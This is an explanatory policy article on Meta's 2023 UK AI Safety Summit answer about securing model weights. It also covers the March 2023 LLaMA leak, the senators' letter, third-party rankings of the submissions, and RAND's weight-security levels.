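# Meta's 2023 UK summit submission on securing model weights

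## What Meta told the UK government about securing model weights

In October 2023, Meta and six other AI companies gave the UK government written accounts of their AI safety policies. The government had requested them ahead of the AI Safety Summit, which it hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. One of the nine parts of Meta's submission, about 260 words long, covers security, including how the company protects its model weights against theft and leaks. Meta had been giving away the weights of its Llama language models, so its promises about secrecy could only apply to weights it had not released.

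### Weights, and why nobody can unpublish them

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine what it does. Anyone who has the file containing them can run and alter the model. The largest version of Llama 2, which Meta published in July 2023, has 70 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) report in *Llama 2* that training this version took about 1.7 million hours of computing on graphics chips, which someone who copies the file does not have to repeat.

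When a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can download them, run the model on their own machines, study it, and fine-tune it (train it further on examples of their choosing). Meta (2023) defended publishing weights in its submission, arguing that thousands of open-source contributors find risks in AI systems faster and help to fix them. But users can also fine-tune a model to remove its safeguards, and the developer can do little about it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can push a repair to every user at once. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a company that has published the weights cannot guarantee that users will adopt an update, and it cannot roll back the copies that people have already stored or posted elsewhere.

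British officials held the same view in 2023. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a paper of suggested practices, gave open-sourcing as its example of "irreversible deployment", but added that the benefits for researchers may in some cases outweigh the risks. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023), from the Bletchley discussions, also recorded that nobody can withdraw an open model with dangerous capabilities.

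A company that plans to publish a model still has reason to secure it before release. The UK Government paper warns that someone could steal a model before its developer has applied important safeguards. A leak also prevents the developer from deciding whether to publish, as happened to Meta in March 2023, when the weights of its first LLaMA model leaked.

### The request

Michelle Donelan, then Technology Secretary, asked the companies for their policies in September 2023 (UK Government, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*). Ministers had told Parliament that month that the summit should settle, among other things, "appropriate measures which individual organisations should take" (UK Parliament, *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update*, 2023).

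The answers came out on 27 October. The UK Government page that collects them lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. (The press release of the same day counts only six companies and leaves out Inflection.) Each company had to cover nine areas:

- responsible capability scaling, meaning rules fixed in advance for what to do as models grow more dangerous
- model evaluations and red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults
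- model reporting and information sharing
- security controls, including securing model weights
- a reporting structure for vulnerabilities
- identifiers of AI-generated material
- research on the risks of AI
- preventing and monitoring misuse
- controls and audits of training data

The government published its own paper alongside the answers, which listed practices under each heading. The paper offered these as a "potential menu" and required none.

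Meta followed the nine headings closely, but its answers varied in length. It wrote at length about the testing of Llama 2. Under the heading on monitoring for misuse, it wrote only "See response above", referring to an earlier answer about user feedback and bug reports. The security answer is between these two in length, with ten sentences in two paragraphs.

### What Meta said it was already doing

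Meta began by describing the range of its work, from open research that uses only public data to the proprietary models behind its consumer products. It said that it uses computing environments "appropriately secured for the level of sensitivity of the project". This principle is sensible, since an experiment on public data does not need heavy security. But Meta did not say how many levels of sensitivity it has, who assigns a project to one, or what protections a higher level adds. It is also unclear where a Llama model falls in this range in the months before its release, when it isn't yet open research and may never become a proprietary product.

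Meta also said that staff actively manage these environments, that the environments have physical security, and that "a variety of insider threat detection programs" supports them in proportion to the risk. Such programs look for signs that someone with legitimate access might steal, leak or tamper with the weights, such as an employee copying far more data than the job requires. Meta gave no detail on any of these three measures.

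The answer up to this point is in the present tense and applies to Meta's AI work generally, whatever the model. This is also the only part of the answer with no counterpart in a document Meta had signed three months earlier.

### What Meta promised, and where the words came from

That document is the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the text of eight voluntary commitments that Meta and six other companies made to the US government in July 2023. Four of the seven sentences in Meta's second paragraph only introduce the document, and two of them appear almost word for word in three other parts of the submission. The other three sentences contain the promise and follow commitment 3, on "proprietary and unreleased model weights", clause by clause.

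| Subject | White House, commitment 3 | Meta, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the weights | Companies "will treat" unreleased weights "for models in scope" as "core intellectual property" | "we are committed to treating them as core intellectual property", for "frontier AI systems as defined in the White House Commitments" |
| Access | Only "those whose job function requires it" | Only "those whose job function requires" |
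| Insiders | "establishing a robust insider threat detection program" | "will have in place a robust insider threat detection program" |
| Environment | "storing and working with the weights" in an "appropriately secure environment" | "work with the weights" in an "appropriately secure environment" |
| What this should prevent | "unsanctioned release" | "unapproved release" |

Meta added nothing of substance here, but it left out the word "storing". That might matter, because weights are stored on disk much of the time, and those stored files are what a thief would want. But the omission probably isn't a loophole, because Meta confirmed in the same paragraph that it had signed the full commitment.

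Meta undertook to protect these weights as "core intellectual property", in the same way as its "most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets", but outsiders do not know how it protects those. Meta also did not say which attackers it was defending against. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a guest post on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, Ee and O'Brien noted that US officials had warned of attempts by states such as China to steal leading models. Stopping a foreign intelligence service takes far stronger security than stopping a careless employee, and "appropriately secure" could describe either level.

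The term "unapproved release" leaves Meta free to approve any release it likes. Ee and O'Brien counted this among the notable gaps in the July commitments, in which the companies agreed to release weights only when they intend to but did not explain how they would decide. Companies that sell access to a model keep its weights secret by default, but for Meta the promise protected its freedom to choose when to publish them.

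Meta states all its concrete undertakings in the future tense: it "will limit" access, "will have in place" a detection program, and "will work" in a secure environment. This looks strange because the White House had said three months earlier that the companies were making the commitments immediately. One innocent explanation is that Meta had no model to which the promise applied.

### Which models the promise covered

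The White House limited the July commitments to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". It named OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for image generation, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. Meta adopted this definition in its submission.

Llama 2 performed well below GPT-4. Touvron and colleagues, who acknowledged "a large gap", reported that its largest version scored 68.9 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 86.4 for GPT-4. The scores were 56.8 and 92.0 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 29.9 and 67.0 on the programming test HumanEval. Meta had already published the weights of that version and two smaller ones, so they were no longer secret.

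A fourth version of Llama 2, with 34 billion parameters, is a better test of Meta's promise about unreleased weights. Meta trained it but held it back because, as Touvron and colleagues explained, the company had not had time to red-team it sufficiently. Epoch AI's *Llama 2-34B* page lists its weights as closed. The promise did not cover this model, even though Meta had withheld it for a safety reason, because it was weaker than the 70-billion-parameter model on most of the tests and so even further from GPT-4. Only Meta's general remarks about environments suited to a project's sensitivity applied to it.

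The case is less clear for image models, because DALL-E 2 was easier to surpass. Dai, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Emu*, described a Meta image generator whose pictures human raters preferred on visual appeal to those of SDXL, a strong publicly available model, about 70% of the time. Yu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Autoregressive Multi-Modal Models*, reported a record score for another Meta model, CM3Leon, on a standard measure of how closely generated images resemble real ones. Both results are inconclusive, because Dai and colleagues used SDXL as their benchmark, Yu and colleagues' table of results has no row for DALL-E 2, and Dai and colleagues argued that the measure behind CM3Leon's record matches human judgement poorly. The White House also never said how to establish that one model is "overall more powerful" than another. No language model that Meta had announced by October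 2023 qualified, but an image model whose weights it kept private could well have.

The word "current" is also ambiguous. If it refers to July 2023, the promise would cover any later Meta model that surpassed GPT-4. If it refers to the frontier at any given time, the promise would cover a Meta model only if it surpassed every model already released, and a company that stayed slightly behind its rivals would never be bound.

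When eight more companies signed in September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) kept commitment 3 as it was but extended the scope to any model more powerful than the signing company's own best. Under that wording, a stronger successor to Llama 2 would have counted even if it trailed GPT-4. Meta had signed in July, and it referred to July in its submission. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) sets out both versions of the scope. It also notes that the commitments outlived President Biden's executive order on AI, which the next administration rescinded. It gave Meta no credit for weight security on the public evidence.

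### Meta's answer against the government's eight practices

The UK Government paper lists eight practices under its security heading. Comparing Meta's answer with them is slightly unfair to Meta, since the list came out on the same day as the answers and no company had to follow it. But the list gives a fair idea of what a fuller answer could have contained.

| Practice in the UK paper | Meta's security answer |
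|---|---|
| Strong cyber security across AI systems, infrastructure and supply chains | Touches: secured and managed environments, but nothing on suppliers or security evaluations |
| Knowing the assets in an AI system and protecting them | Addresses for weights; silent on training data, prompts and version control |
| Keeping developers' and leaders' understanding of security risk current | Omits |
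| Incident response plans and trained responders | Omits |
| Ongoing monitoring of system behaviour for signs of attack | Omits |
| Helping users to use AI systems securely | Omits here; other parts of the submission cover developer guidance and bug reports |
| Joint management of physical, personnel and cyber risks | Touches: physical security and insider threats, but no risk register or overall strategy |
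| Personnel controls against insider risk | Addresses detection and access; omits staff screening, training and board responsibility |

Meta's answer is strongest on insiders and on treating weights as a valuable asset, the two subjects that commitment 3 also stresses. For weights in particular, the most serious omission seems to be incident response. Officials described security incidents as inevitable and advised companies to plan for them. The first hours after an incident involving weights probably matter most, while few copies exist. Meta did not say who would act in those hours or whom it would tell.

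Meta's silence on suppliers and screening also matters because people outside a company's permanent staff often work on its models. The UK Government paper recommends screening everyone with access to an organisation's assets, including contract workers. It also suggests that, where security is in doubt, outside evaluators should work through an interface that prevents weights from being copied out of the developer's systems. Elsewhere in its submission, Meta reported that contract workers and external vendors had helped to red-team Llama 2, but it did not say whether any of them could access the weights.

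## The LLaMA leak of March 2023 and what the promise would have changed

The weights of Meta's first LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, about a week after Meta announced the model. Seven months later, in October, Meta told the UK government that it would guard against an "unapproved release". The leak was such a release, so it is a good test of that promise.

### How the weights got out

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion weights. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the company said it wanted to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse". It licensed the model for noncommercial research and gave the weights case by case to applicants from universities, governments, civil society and industry laboratories. Approved applicants downloaded the files to their own machines.

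On 3 March, someone posted a torrent of the weights on the anonymous message board 4chan. Torrent users download a file in pieces from one another's computers, so there is no central copy to delete. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reports that the researcher Matthew Di Ferrante compared the files with Meta's official version and found them identical. Someone then proposed adding the torrent to Meta's LLaMA page on the code-sharing site GitHub, under the title "save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently". Analytics India Magazine's *Meta's LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* reports that the proposal included a link to Meta's application form, apparently to mock it.

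A second way to download the weights appeared almost at once. Shawn Presser, an AI engineer who posts online as shawwn (2023), started downloading the torrent and noticed that it contained a working link to Meta's own server. The leaker had apparently left in their personal download link from Meta. Presser published the link, and Meta shut it off within about two hours. Presser started work on a replacement and about 90 minutes later had a full copy on a commercial hosting service that charged nothing for downloads.

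The files were easy to copy because they were small for what they contained. The largest model has 65 billion weights at two bytes each, or 130 gigabytes. All four models together have about 118 billion weights, or 236 gigabytes, and the full set Presser copied was 235 gigabytes. The torrent ran at about 11 megabytes a second, so the set took around six hours to download. Meta's server delivered 220 megabytes a second, fast enough to download the set in 18 minutes and the largest model in 10.

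Running the largest model was harder. Stella Biderman, director of the non-profit research laboratory EleutherAI, told reporters that most people did not own the hardware. But the hardware requirements were already falling. One user stored each weight in one byte instead of two, which shrank the largest model to about 65 gigabytes, and ran it on a single rented graphics card for $1.50 an hour.

Meta responded with takedown requests. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* describes an early one, against a user's GitHub repository. On 20 March, in a *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), a contractor acting for Meta asked GitHub to remove Presser's repository. GitHub applied the request to 403 repositories, nearly all copies of Presser's. But his repository held a download script, not the weights. The notice also came 17 days after the torrent appeared, and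 a notice to GitHub could not take the torrent down.

Meta did not deny the leak. A spokesperson told Vice that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process". The spokesperson said the company still believed its release strategy balanced "responsibility and openness". Meta kept sharing LLaMA with approved researchers.

### Theft, leak, onward sharing or publication

People have called what happened to LLaMA a leak, a theft and a release. Weights can leave a developer in four ways, and each needs a different defence.

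| Event | Who lets the weights out | What the developer can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Theft from the developer's servers | An outsider who breaks in | Secure its networks and storage |
| Leak by an insider | An employee or contractor with internal access | Limit access and watch for unusual copying |
| Onward sharing | An outsider to whom the developer gave a copy | Vet recipients, bind them by licence and trace copies, or hand out no copies |
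| Deliberate publication | The developer | Decide carefully, since it cannot reverse the decision |

The evidence suggests that someone with approved access passed the weights on. The strongest evidence is that the torrent contained a download link of the kind Meta sent to people it had approved. Presser doubted that an employee was responsible, and Noor Al-Sibai, in *Facebook's Powerful ChatGPT Competitor Leaks on 4Chan*, also thought the source was most likely someone with early access. None of the press reports from that month describes a break-in at Meta. Meta is also unlikely to have published the weights deliberately, since it sent takedown notices.

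This is still an inference, since the link shows only whose access the leaker used. That person may have applied honestly and later changed their mind, applied under false pretences, or passed the link to somebody else. An employee could also have used an outsider's link as cover, though nothing suggests this. The spokesperson's remark about circumventing the approval process is consistent with several of these possibilities. Meta could probably have found out more. Presser expected that it could match the link against its list of recipients, and Analytics India Magazine reported that the torrent contained an identifier meant for tracing leakers. If Meta traced the source, it does not seem to have published the result.

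It is also unclear how carefully Meta chose its recipients. The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMA leak shows secure AI deployment is more of a pipe dream* cites Reddit users who said Meta granted access without asking many questions. Anonymous comments are weak evidence, but Meta has not given the figures that would show how selective it was.

Presser's download was separate from the original leak. Presser copied the weights directly from Meta's server using a link meant for someone else, which is closer to exfiltration than to onward sharing. This required no break-in because the link evidently worked for anyone who had it, and it still worked after the torrent appeared.

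### The senators' letter

On 6 June 2023, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senior Democrat and Republican on the U.S. Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They put "leak" in quotation marks and argued that Meta had released LLaMA with "seemingly minimal protections" and "should have known that LLaMA would be broadly disseminated". They called its appearance on a torrent site regrettable but predictable.

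The charge that Meta should have expected the leak is strong, because a gated release fails as soon as one recipient shares the files. If Meta had approved 1,000 people and each independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of sharing the weights, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 63%. These numbers are illustrative, as Meta has not said how many people it approved. The senators asked for that number and for the criteria Meta had used to vet applicants.

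They also asked which technical and administrative safeguards Meta had put in place to prevent public spread, and what it had done since to track copies and limit damage. They asked whether Meta had considered giving researchers access through an API (an interface for sending requests to a model on the developer's servers) or in a restricted environment run by Meta, and whether it had any policy on when a model should not be public at all. They wanted answers by 15 June.

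The senators' evidence on misuse was weaker. They pointed out that ChatGPT refused to write a note in which a fraudster poses as someone's son and asks for money, while LLaMA wrote it. But Meta had released LLaMA as a raw foundation model, without the further training that teaches a chatbot to refuse, so the comparison is little evidence of how careful Meta in particular was. The senators also gave two examples of how people had already used the model. One was a tool for automating conversations on the dating app Tinder, and the other was Alpaca, a Stanford chatbot that its makers took offline after it gave false and troubling answers. According to VentureBeat, Stanford had received the weights from Meta under the research licence, so Alpaca did not depend on the leak.

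The senators wrote that open software and data can be "an extraordinary resource", and that full access to a model allows research and testing that closed systems do not readily permit. They also worried that centralising AI expertise would entrench the largest technology companies. But they objected that developers of centralised models can update them and respond to abuse more effectively, "at least at this stage".

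No written reply from Meta appears to be public. VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to "an open science-based approach" at a company meeting that week. Reports emerged a week later that Meta planned to make the next version of LLaMA available for commercial use.

### Whether the leak did harm

Chris Meserole, then at the Brookings Institution, thought that Meta had ended up "in the worst place of all". He explained in CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* that the model was still fairly closed to the general public, yet any malicious actor who looked for it could get it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was more concerned about the trend than about LLaMA itself. He argued that because nobody fully knows what such models can do, each one that is widely distributed adds to the chance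 that someone will find a dangerous capability.

Several researchers thought the risk was small. Christopher Manning, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, told VentureBeat that releasing LLaMA was not "an unacceptable risk", because its models were smaller and less capable than the best from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The LLaMA models were better than earlier open models but not dramatically bigger. Manning also doubted that the release had changed much, because a research institute backed by the United Arab Emirates had by then published Falcon, a better model with 40 billion weights. Vipul Ved Prakash, whose company Together was building an open equivalent of LLaMA, said that spammers had much cheaper methods than language models.

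Presser went further and expected the benefits to outweigh the harm by at least ten to one. Neither Prakash nor Presser was neutral, and the ratio is a guess. Still, three months after the leak, the senators could cite little actual damage. That is only mild evidence for the defenders, because a fraudster who uses a private copy of a model leaves no record with its developer.

The two sides disagreed less about LLaMA than they seemed to. Manning's argument depended on LLaMA being weaker than the leading models, and Presser rejected comparisons with home experiments on nuclear weapons because "we're not there yet". Neither argument would justify being relaxed about a leak of a far more capable model. Clark worried that developers might not know in advance which model would be that capable.

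### Applying the October promise to LLaMA

Meta's October promise applied to unreleased weights of frontier models. If Meta had made it before February 2023, it would have covered LLaMA only if LLaMA was a frontier model and its weights were unreleased.

Whether LLaMA counted as unreleased depends on whether a gated release counts as a release. Meta had not made the weights publicly downloadable, and in its takedown notice it asserted that nobody could distribute LLaMA without its written permission. But it had announced that it was "publicly releasing" the model. The White House text has no definition of "unreleased". The weights clearly qualified before 24 February, but afterwards Meta could have argued either way.

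LLaMA fails the frontier test more clearly. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that the July 2023 scope excludes any model that merely equals GPT-4, and LLaMA was well below that level.

It is fairer to compare LLaMA with the models of February 2023, before GPT-4 came out. *LLaMA* (2023) describes the largest version as "competitive with" the best models, such as DeepMind's Chinchilla and Google's PaLM. This suggests that it roughly matched them, while the scope requires a model to surpass its rivals. But the scope compares a model only with released ones, and Google had not yet released PaLM. The paper also reports that even the 13-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on most tests. So Meta could perhaps have called LLaMA a frontier model for a few weeks, but it would not have had to.

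If LLaMA had been in scope, the limit on access would have mattered most. Meta promised to restrict the weights to "those whose job function requires" access. If this means jobs at Meta, the company could not have given copies to outside researchers, and the leak could not have happened as it did. But an academic who studies language models also has a job that arguably requires the weights, and on that reading Meta could have run the same application process. Meta could also have said that the limit ends once it approves a release. This last reading seems the most natural, because the promise was about preventing releases that Meta had not approved, and Meta had approved sending the weights to these researchers.

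The other clauses would have done less to prevent the leak. An insider threat program at Meta would not have detected a recipient making a torrent outside the company. The "appropriately secure environment" was where Meta itself worked with the weights, so it would not have covered recipients' computers. Treating the weights as "core intellectual property" might have made Meta more reluctant to send them out, but companies do share valuable secrets under licence, and Meta shared the weights under one.

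Meta's general principle that security should match a project's sensitivity was not limited to frontier models, so it would have applied to LLaMA. But it probably would have required little. LLaMA was near the low end of Meta's sensitivity range, since Meta had trained it on public data and, as a spokesperson told Fortune (2023), was not using it in its products.

The promise would therefore most likely have changed nothing about the leak, unless Meta had read the access clause strictly. A strict reading would have left Meta with access through an interface, the option the senators raised and one that Meta listed as a separate form of deployment in its 2026 framework. Recipients could not then have shared the files, because they would not have had them. But researchers would have lost much of what they wanted, such as the freedom to inspect the weights and retrain the model as Stanford did.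 A simpler fix would have been a download link that expired after one use, which would have blocked Presser's fast copy but not the torrent.

On 18 July 2023 Meta published Llama 2 under the *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023), which allowed others to reproduce and distribute the model on set terms. In March, Meta had treated passing on LLaMA's weights as infringement. In its October submission, Meta presented the release of Llama 2 as an example of its careful approach and did not mention the LLaMA leak.

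## What a company that publishes weights still has to protect, and what critics said

Anyone who accepted Meta's licence could download Llama 2, so stealing it shortly before its release would have gained a thief only a little time. Why should an open-weight developer guard its weights at all?

### Whether theft only brings the date forward

The argument against securing weights that a developer plans to publish is that a thief gets only what everyone will get later, and getting it early does little harm. RAND, the US research organisation, accepted part of this argument in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), writing that once a model is public there is "no longer value in securing specific copies of it". That point doesn't cover the months before publication, or models that stay private.

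Meta does not publish all of its models. In March 2024 it commented to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency that was collecting views on open weights. Meta said it had given Audiobox, a model that generates audio, to only a small group of researchers because people could use it to impersonate voices. It had also held back a model that decodes images from brain activity. The cost of training is another reason to protect weights, and Meta cited estimates that training a large language model would cost over $1 billion within a few years. Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta was keeping its more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary. A developer may not know when training starts whether it will publish the model, and if the weights are stolen it can no longer choose.

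A thief may also get a different file from the one the public gets. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained a version to perform malicious tasks, to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, describes this test as part of OpenAI's decision to publish. Anyone who stole that version would have had a model that a skilled team had tried to make harmful.

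A version that merely lacks safety training is less worth stealing. Meta published the raw Llama 2 alongside the chat version, and users can cheaply remove the safeguards from any published model. Özcan and colleagues counted hundreds of copies of gpt-oss with the safeguards removed. Guarding the raw version therefore protects little unless the developer publishes no version of the model.

The harm from a theft of weights before release depends on what the developer would have done in the remaining time. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for extra safety tests. *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) reports that Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training and checked it against its risk thresholds before publishing it. If the tests find nothing, a theft a month earlier probably did little damage. But if one model in twenty turned out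 to be too dangerous to publish, nobody could undo the theft of that one. The developer cannot tell beforehand which model it will be, so it has to protect all twenty.

The argument also leaves out tampering. An intruder who can alter the weights before release could plant a hidden fault, which the developer would then distribute to everyone who downloads the model. This is a greater risk for an open-weight developer than for a closed one, which can replace a bad file on its own servers. Publishing a checksum (a short code computed from the file) lets users confirm that they have the file the developer uploaded, but it doesn't reveal changes made before the developer computed the code. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) recommended development standards that create a "chain of custody", so that people can trace a deployed model back to the company that made it. Meta's promise to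 reduce the risk of "unapproved release" does not cover tampering.

Some secrets also remain after a company publishes a model's weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* covers the know-how behind a model, which exists in code, documents and people's heads. Someone can pass on part of it in a brief conversation, so it is harder to contain than a large file.

### One model from first checkpoint to publication

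Imagine a developer that trains a language model from January to April, tests it in May and June, and publishes it in July.

In February the developer saves a first checkpoint, a copy of the weights partway through training. The model is still worse than older ones that anyone can download, so a thief could do little with it, but would learn something about the developer's progress and perhaps the model's design.

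By the end of April the raw model is complete, and a theft would do much more damage. RAND cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, which a thief would not have to pay, and estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). Rivals would gain about three months. The developer would also have trouble warning anyone, because it has not yet tested what the model can do.

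In May the testers train a copy to be as harmful as they can make it. That copy is probably the most dangerous file the developer will hold, and it exists just when more people need access. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) pointed out in its comment to the NTIA that weights are safer when they are in fewer places.

In June the model has had its safety training and managers are deciding whether to publish the weights. If the weights are stolen then, the developer loses a few weeks of exclusive access and a launch, provided the managers would have published anyway. If they would have withheld the weights for safety reasons, the theft overrides that decision.

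In the last days before release, a thief would gain almost nothing by copying the final files, but an attacker who altered them could do more harm than at any earlier stage. After release, the developer can stop guarding the published weights, but it must still guard or delete the harmful copy it made for testing.

The harm from a theft depends on which file the thief takes and what the tests would have shown, so it does not fall steadily as the release date approaches. Meta promised to protect weights until release, which is the right period, but the promise covered only frontier models.

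### What the reviewers scored

The first systematic comparison of the submissions appeared within days, and Meta came last. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues published it through the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge. Fifteen researchers scored six companies on the 42 practices in the UK government's paper, eight of which concern security. For each practice, a company got 2 points if its policy met it, 1 if it might have, and 0 if it did not, for a maximum of 84. At least two people checked each score.

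Nate Soares of MIRI and Matthew Gray, who had read the six policies more closely than Soares, also ranked them in MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*.

| Company | Leverhulme score | Soares's rank | Gray's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | 1 | 1= |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 3 | 3 |
| Microsoft | 75% | 4 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 74% | 2 | 1= |
| Amazon | 58% | 5 | 5 |
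| Meta | 48% | 6 | 6 |

Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues gave Meta good marks for its research on AI risks and said that it lost points mainly on security and on monitoring misuse. Meta's overall score of 48% is about 40 points. The eight security practices were worth 16 points in total, so a much better security answer could have lifted Meta above Amazon. But even if Meta scored zero on security, full marks there would have raised its overall score only to 67%, still behind the other four companies.

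The researchers scored how clearly each text matched the government's list and could not see anyone's systems, so the score is not evidence that Meta's security was weak. A company could lose as many points for not mentioning a practice as for failing at it. Anthropic, for instance, lost points on data controls because it seemed to have misunderstood the question.

On misuse, the reviewers probably penalised Meta to some extent for publishing weights. They connected its low marks with the "emotive debate" about open-sourcing, and they quoted the government's admission that open developers cannot use many of the methods for preventing misuse. But the same passage suggested that such developers could still try to enforce their licences. Meta had a list of prohibited uses and an address for reporting violations, but it did not set them out in its one-line answer on misuse. Preparing to withdraw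 a model quickly seems to be the hardest practice for an open developer, but no company met it, so it did not lower Meta's marks relative to its rivals'.

The best explanation for the points Meta lost on security is that its answer gave little detail. Publishing its models does not explain the loss, since a company can follow all eight practices and still publish its models.

Soares was harsher and would have failed all six companies. He called Meta's policy the worst, "far worse than Amazon's", though he had only skimmed the texts. Gray summed up Meta's submission as "Believes in open source; fighting the brief at several points". That describes some of it well, such as the answer on reporting vulnerabilities, where Meta argued for open licences. In the security answer, though, Meta accepted the government's premise and repeated what it had already promised the White House.

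Gray also doubted how much anyone could learn from such documents. Unless a company fights the brief or says something plainly foolish, he wrote, "there isn't actually much to evaluate". For example, two companies offered maximum rewards of $15,000 and $20,000 for reporting bugs, a difference that may mean nothing. The agreement among the three rankings is also limited evidence, since all the reviewers read the same documents, and Soares and Gray knew the Leverhulme result. Gray wanted to judge companies by their track records as well. Meta's best-known incident involving weights was the LLaMA leak, which most likely came from an approved recipient and so reveals little about Meta's internal security.

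### Anthropic under the same heading

Anthropic, the top-ranked company, wrote even less than Meta. Its *Security controls including securing model weights* is under 100 words and names no security measure. It refers readers to the company's July 2023 post on frontier model security for details.

In that post Anthropic argued for "two-party control", under which nobody has standing access to critical systems. An employee who needs access has to ask a colleague, give a business reason and accept a time limit. Meta's rule would give access to a disgruntled engineer who works with the weights, because the job requires it, and Meta would then rely on detecting the theft. Under Anthropic's rule, a second person would have to approve the engineer's access first. An outsider who had stolen the engineer's password would need the same approval.

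Anthropic was still implementing these controls in 2023, so it too was partly making a promise, and Gray called the company "aspirational about security". But the promise was specific enough to check later. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, which describes safeguards the company adopted in 2025, lists more than 100 controls, including two-party authorisation for access to weights and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. A 140-gigabyte file, the size of the largest Llama 2, takes about four hours to copy out at 10 megabytes a second but 16 days at 100 kilobytes a second, which gives a security team time to notice.

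Anthropic aimed these controls mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers, and the description of them is its own. Readers can still compare the 2025 list with the 2023 post, but they can't make a similar comparison with Meta's phrase "appropriately secure environment" because it names no specific controls.

### Whether to publish weights at all

Soares objected to Meta publishing weights, not only to its security answer. He expected AI to become so capable, possibly within a year and possibly in decades, that publishing the weights would effectively guarantee human extinction. He also thought publishing was already doing more harm than good, because it lets more groups build advanced AI, which makes it harder for them to slow down together, and encourages researchers to share ideas without considering the long-term consequences. If Soares is right, preventing theft of Meta's weights matters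 less than stopping Meta from publishing them.

MIRI took a milder position with the NTIA five months later. It thought the models of the time probably could not cause a catastrophe, and it acknowledged that open access lets many more researchers study them, which was a reason for more openness. It wanted developers to publish future models only if they could be confident that doing so would cause no significant harm.

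In its defence, Meta told the NTIA that closed models "create an illusion of security", because insiders can leak them and outsiders can steal or imitate them. It argued that if a closed model were stolen, only its developer would know enough about it to limit the harm, whereas a whole community would already have examined an open model. Meta wanted regulators to look at marginal risk, the harm a published model adds to what people can already do with existing tools and closed models. One of its examples was phishing, since criminals wrote deceptive emails long before language models existed.

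The point about leaks is sound, but it supports having other defences as well as secrecy, not taking less care of the weights. Meta also conceded that the developer of an open model "can't issue patches", which weakens the comparison with open-source software that defenders of open weights often make. In VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, Heather Frase argued that open software has been secure because a large community works to make it so. Such a community can find a fault in a published model, but it cannot make every user accept the fix.

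The marginal-risk argument is stronger, though it depends on what else is available. In OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, for example, the larger model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a measure of practical biological knowledge, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). But open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well, so publishing gpt-oss added little risk. The first developer to publish a model with a new dangerous ability could not use this argument.

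Later supporters of open weights have tended to attach conditions. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argued that developers should publish a model only if they have credible evidence that they can manage its risks, and that more capable models should face stricter tests. In their later article, they suggested giving some weights only to verified users. This approach resembles the gated release of LLaMA, which failed within about a week, so it would need much better controls on what recipients do with their copies.

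### Which attackers Meta's promise addressed

For its 2024 study, RAND interviewed more than 30 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights. It also defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) that companies can use to say whom they are defending against. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds | Closest match in Meta's answer |
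|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Least necessary access; multifactor authentication | Access only for those whose job requires it |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Guarded data centres; tracking of all copies | "Physically secure" environments |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Insider threat program; interfaces that hinder copying; approval by several people | "Robust insider threat detection program" |
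| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage; hardware limits on outgoing data | None |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; eight independent layers of security | None |

Meta wrote its answer before these levels existed, so any match is an estimate. Its emphasis on insiders suggests it was aiming for about SL3, since RAND does not count insiders among the attackers that SL2 should stop. But Meta mentioned few of the measures that SL3 requires. It also did not say how many people had access to the weights. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about this number, and some thought weights could not be secure unless it fell to the low tens. Meta's clauses plausibly address dishonest employees and ordinary criminals, but nothing in them suggests a defence against a state.

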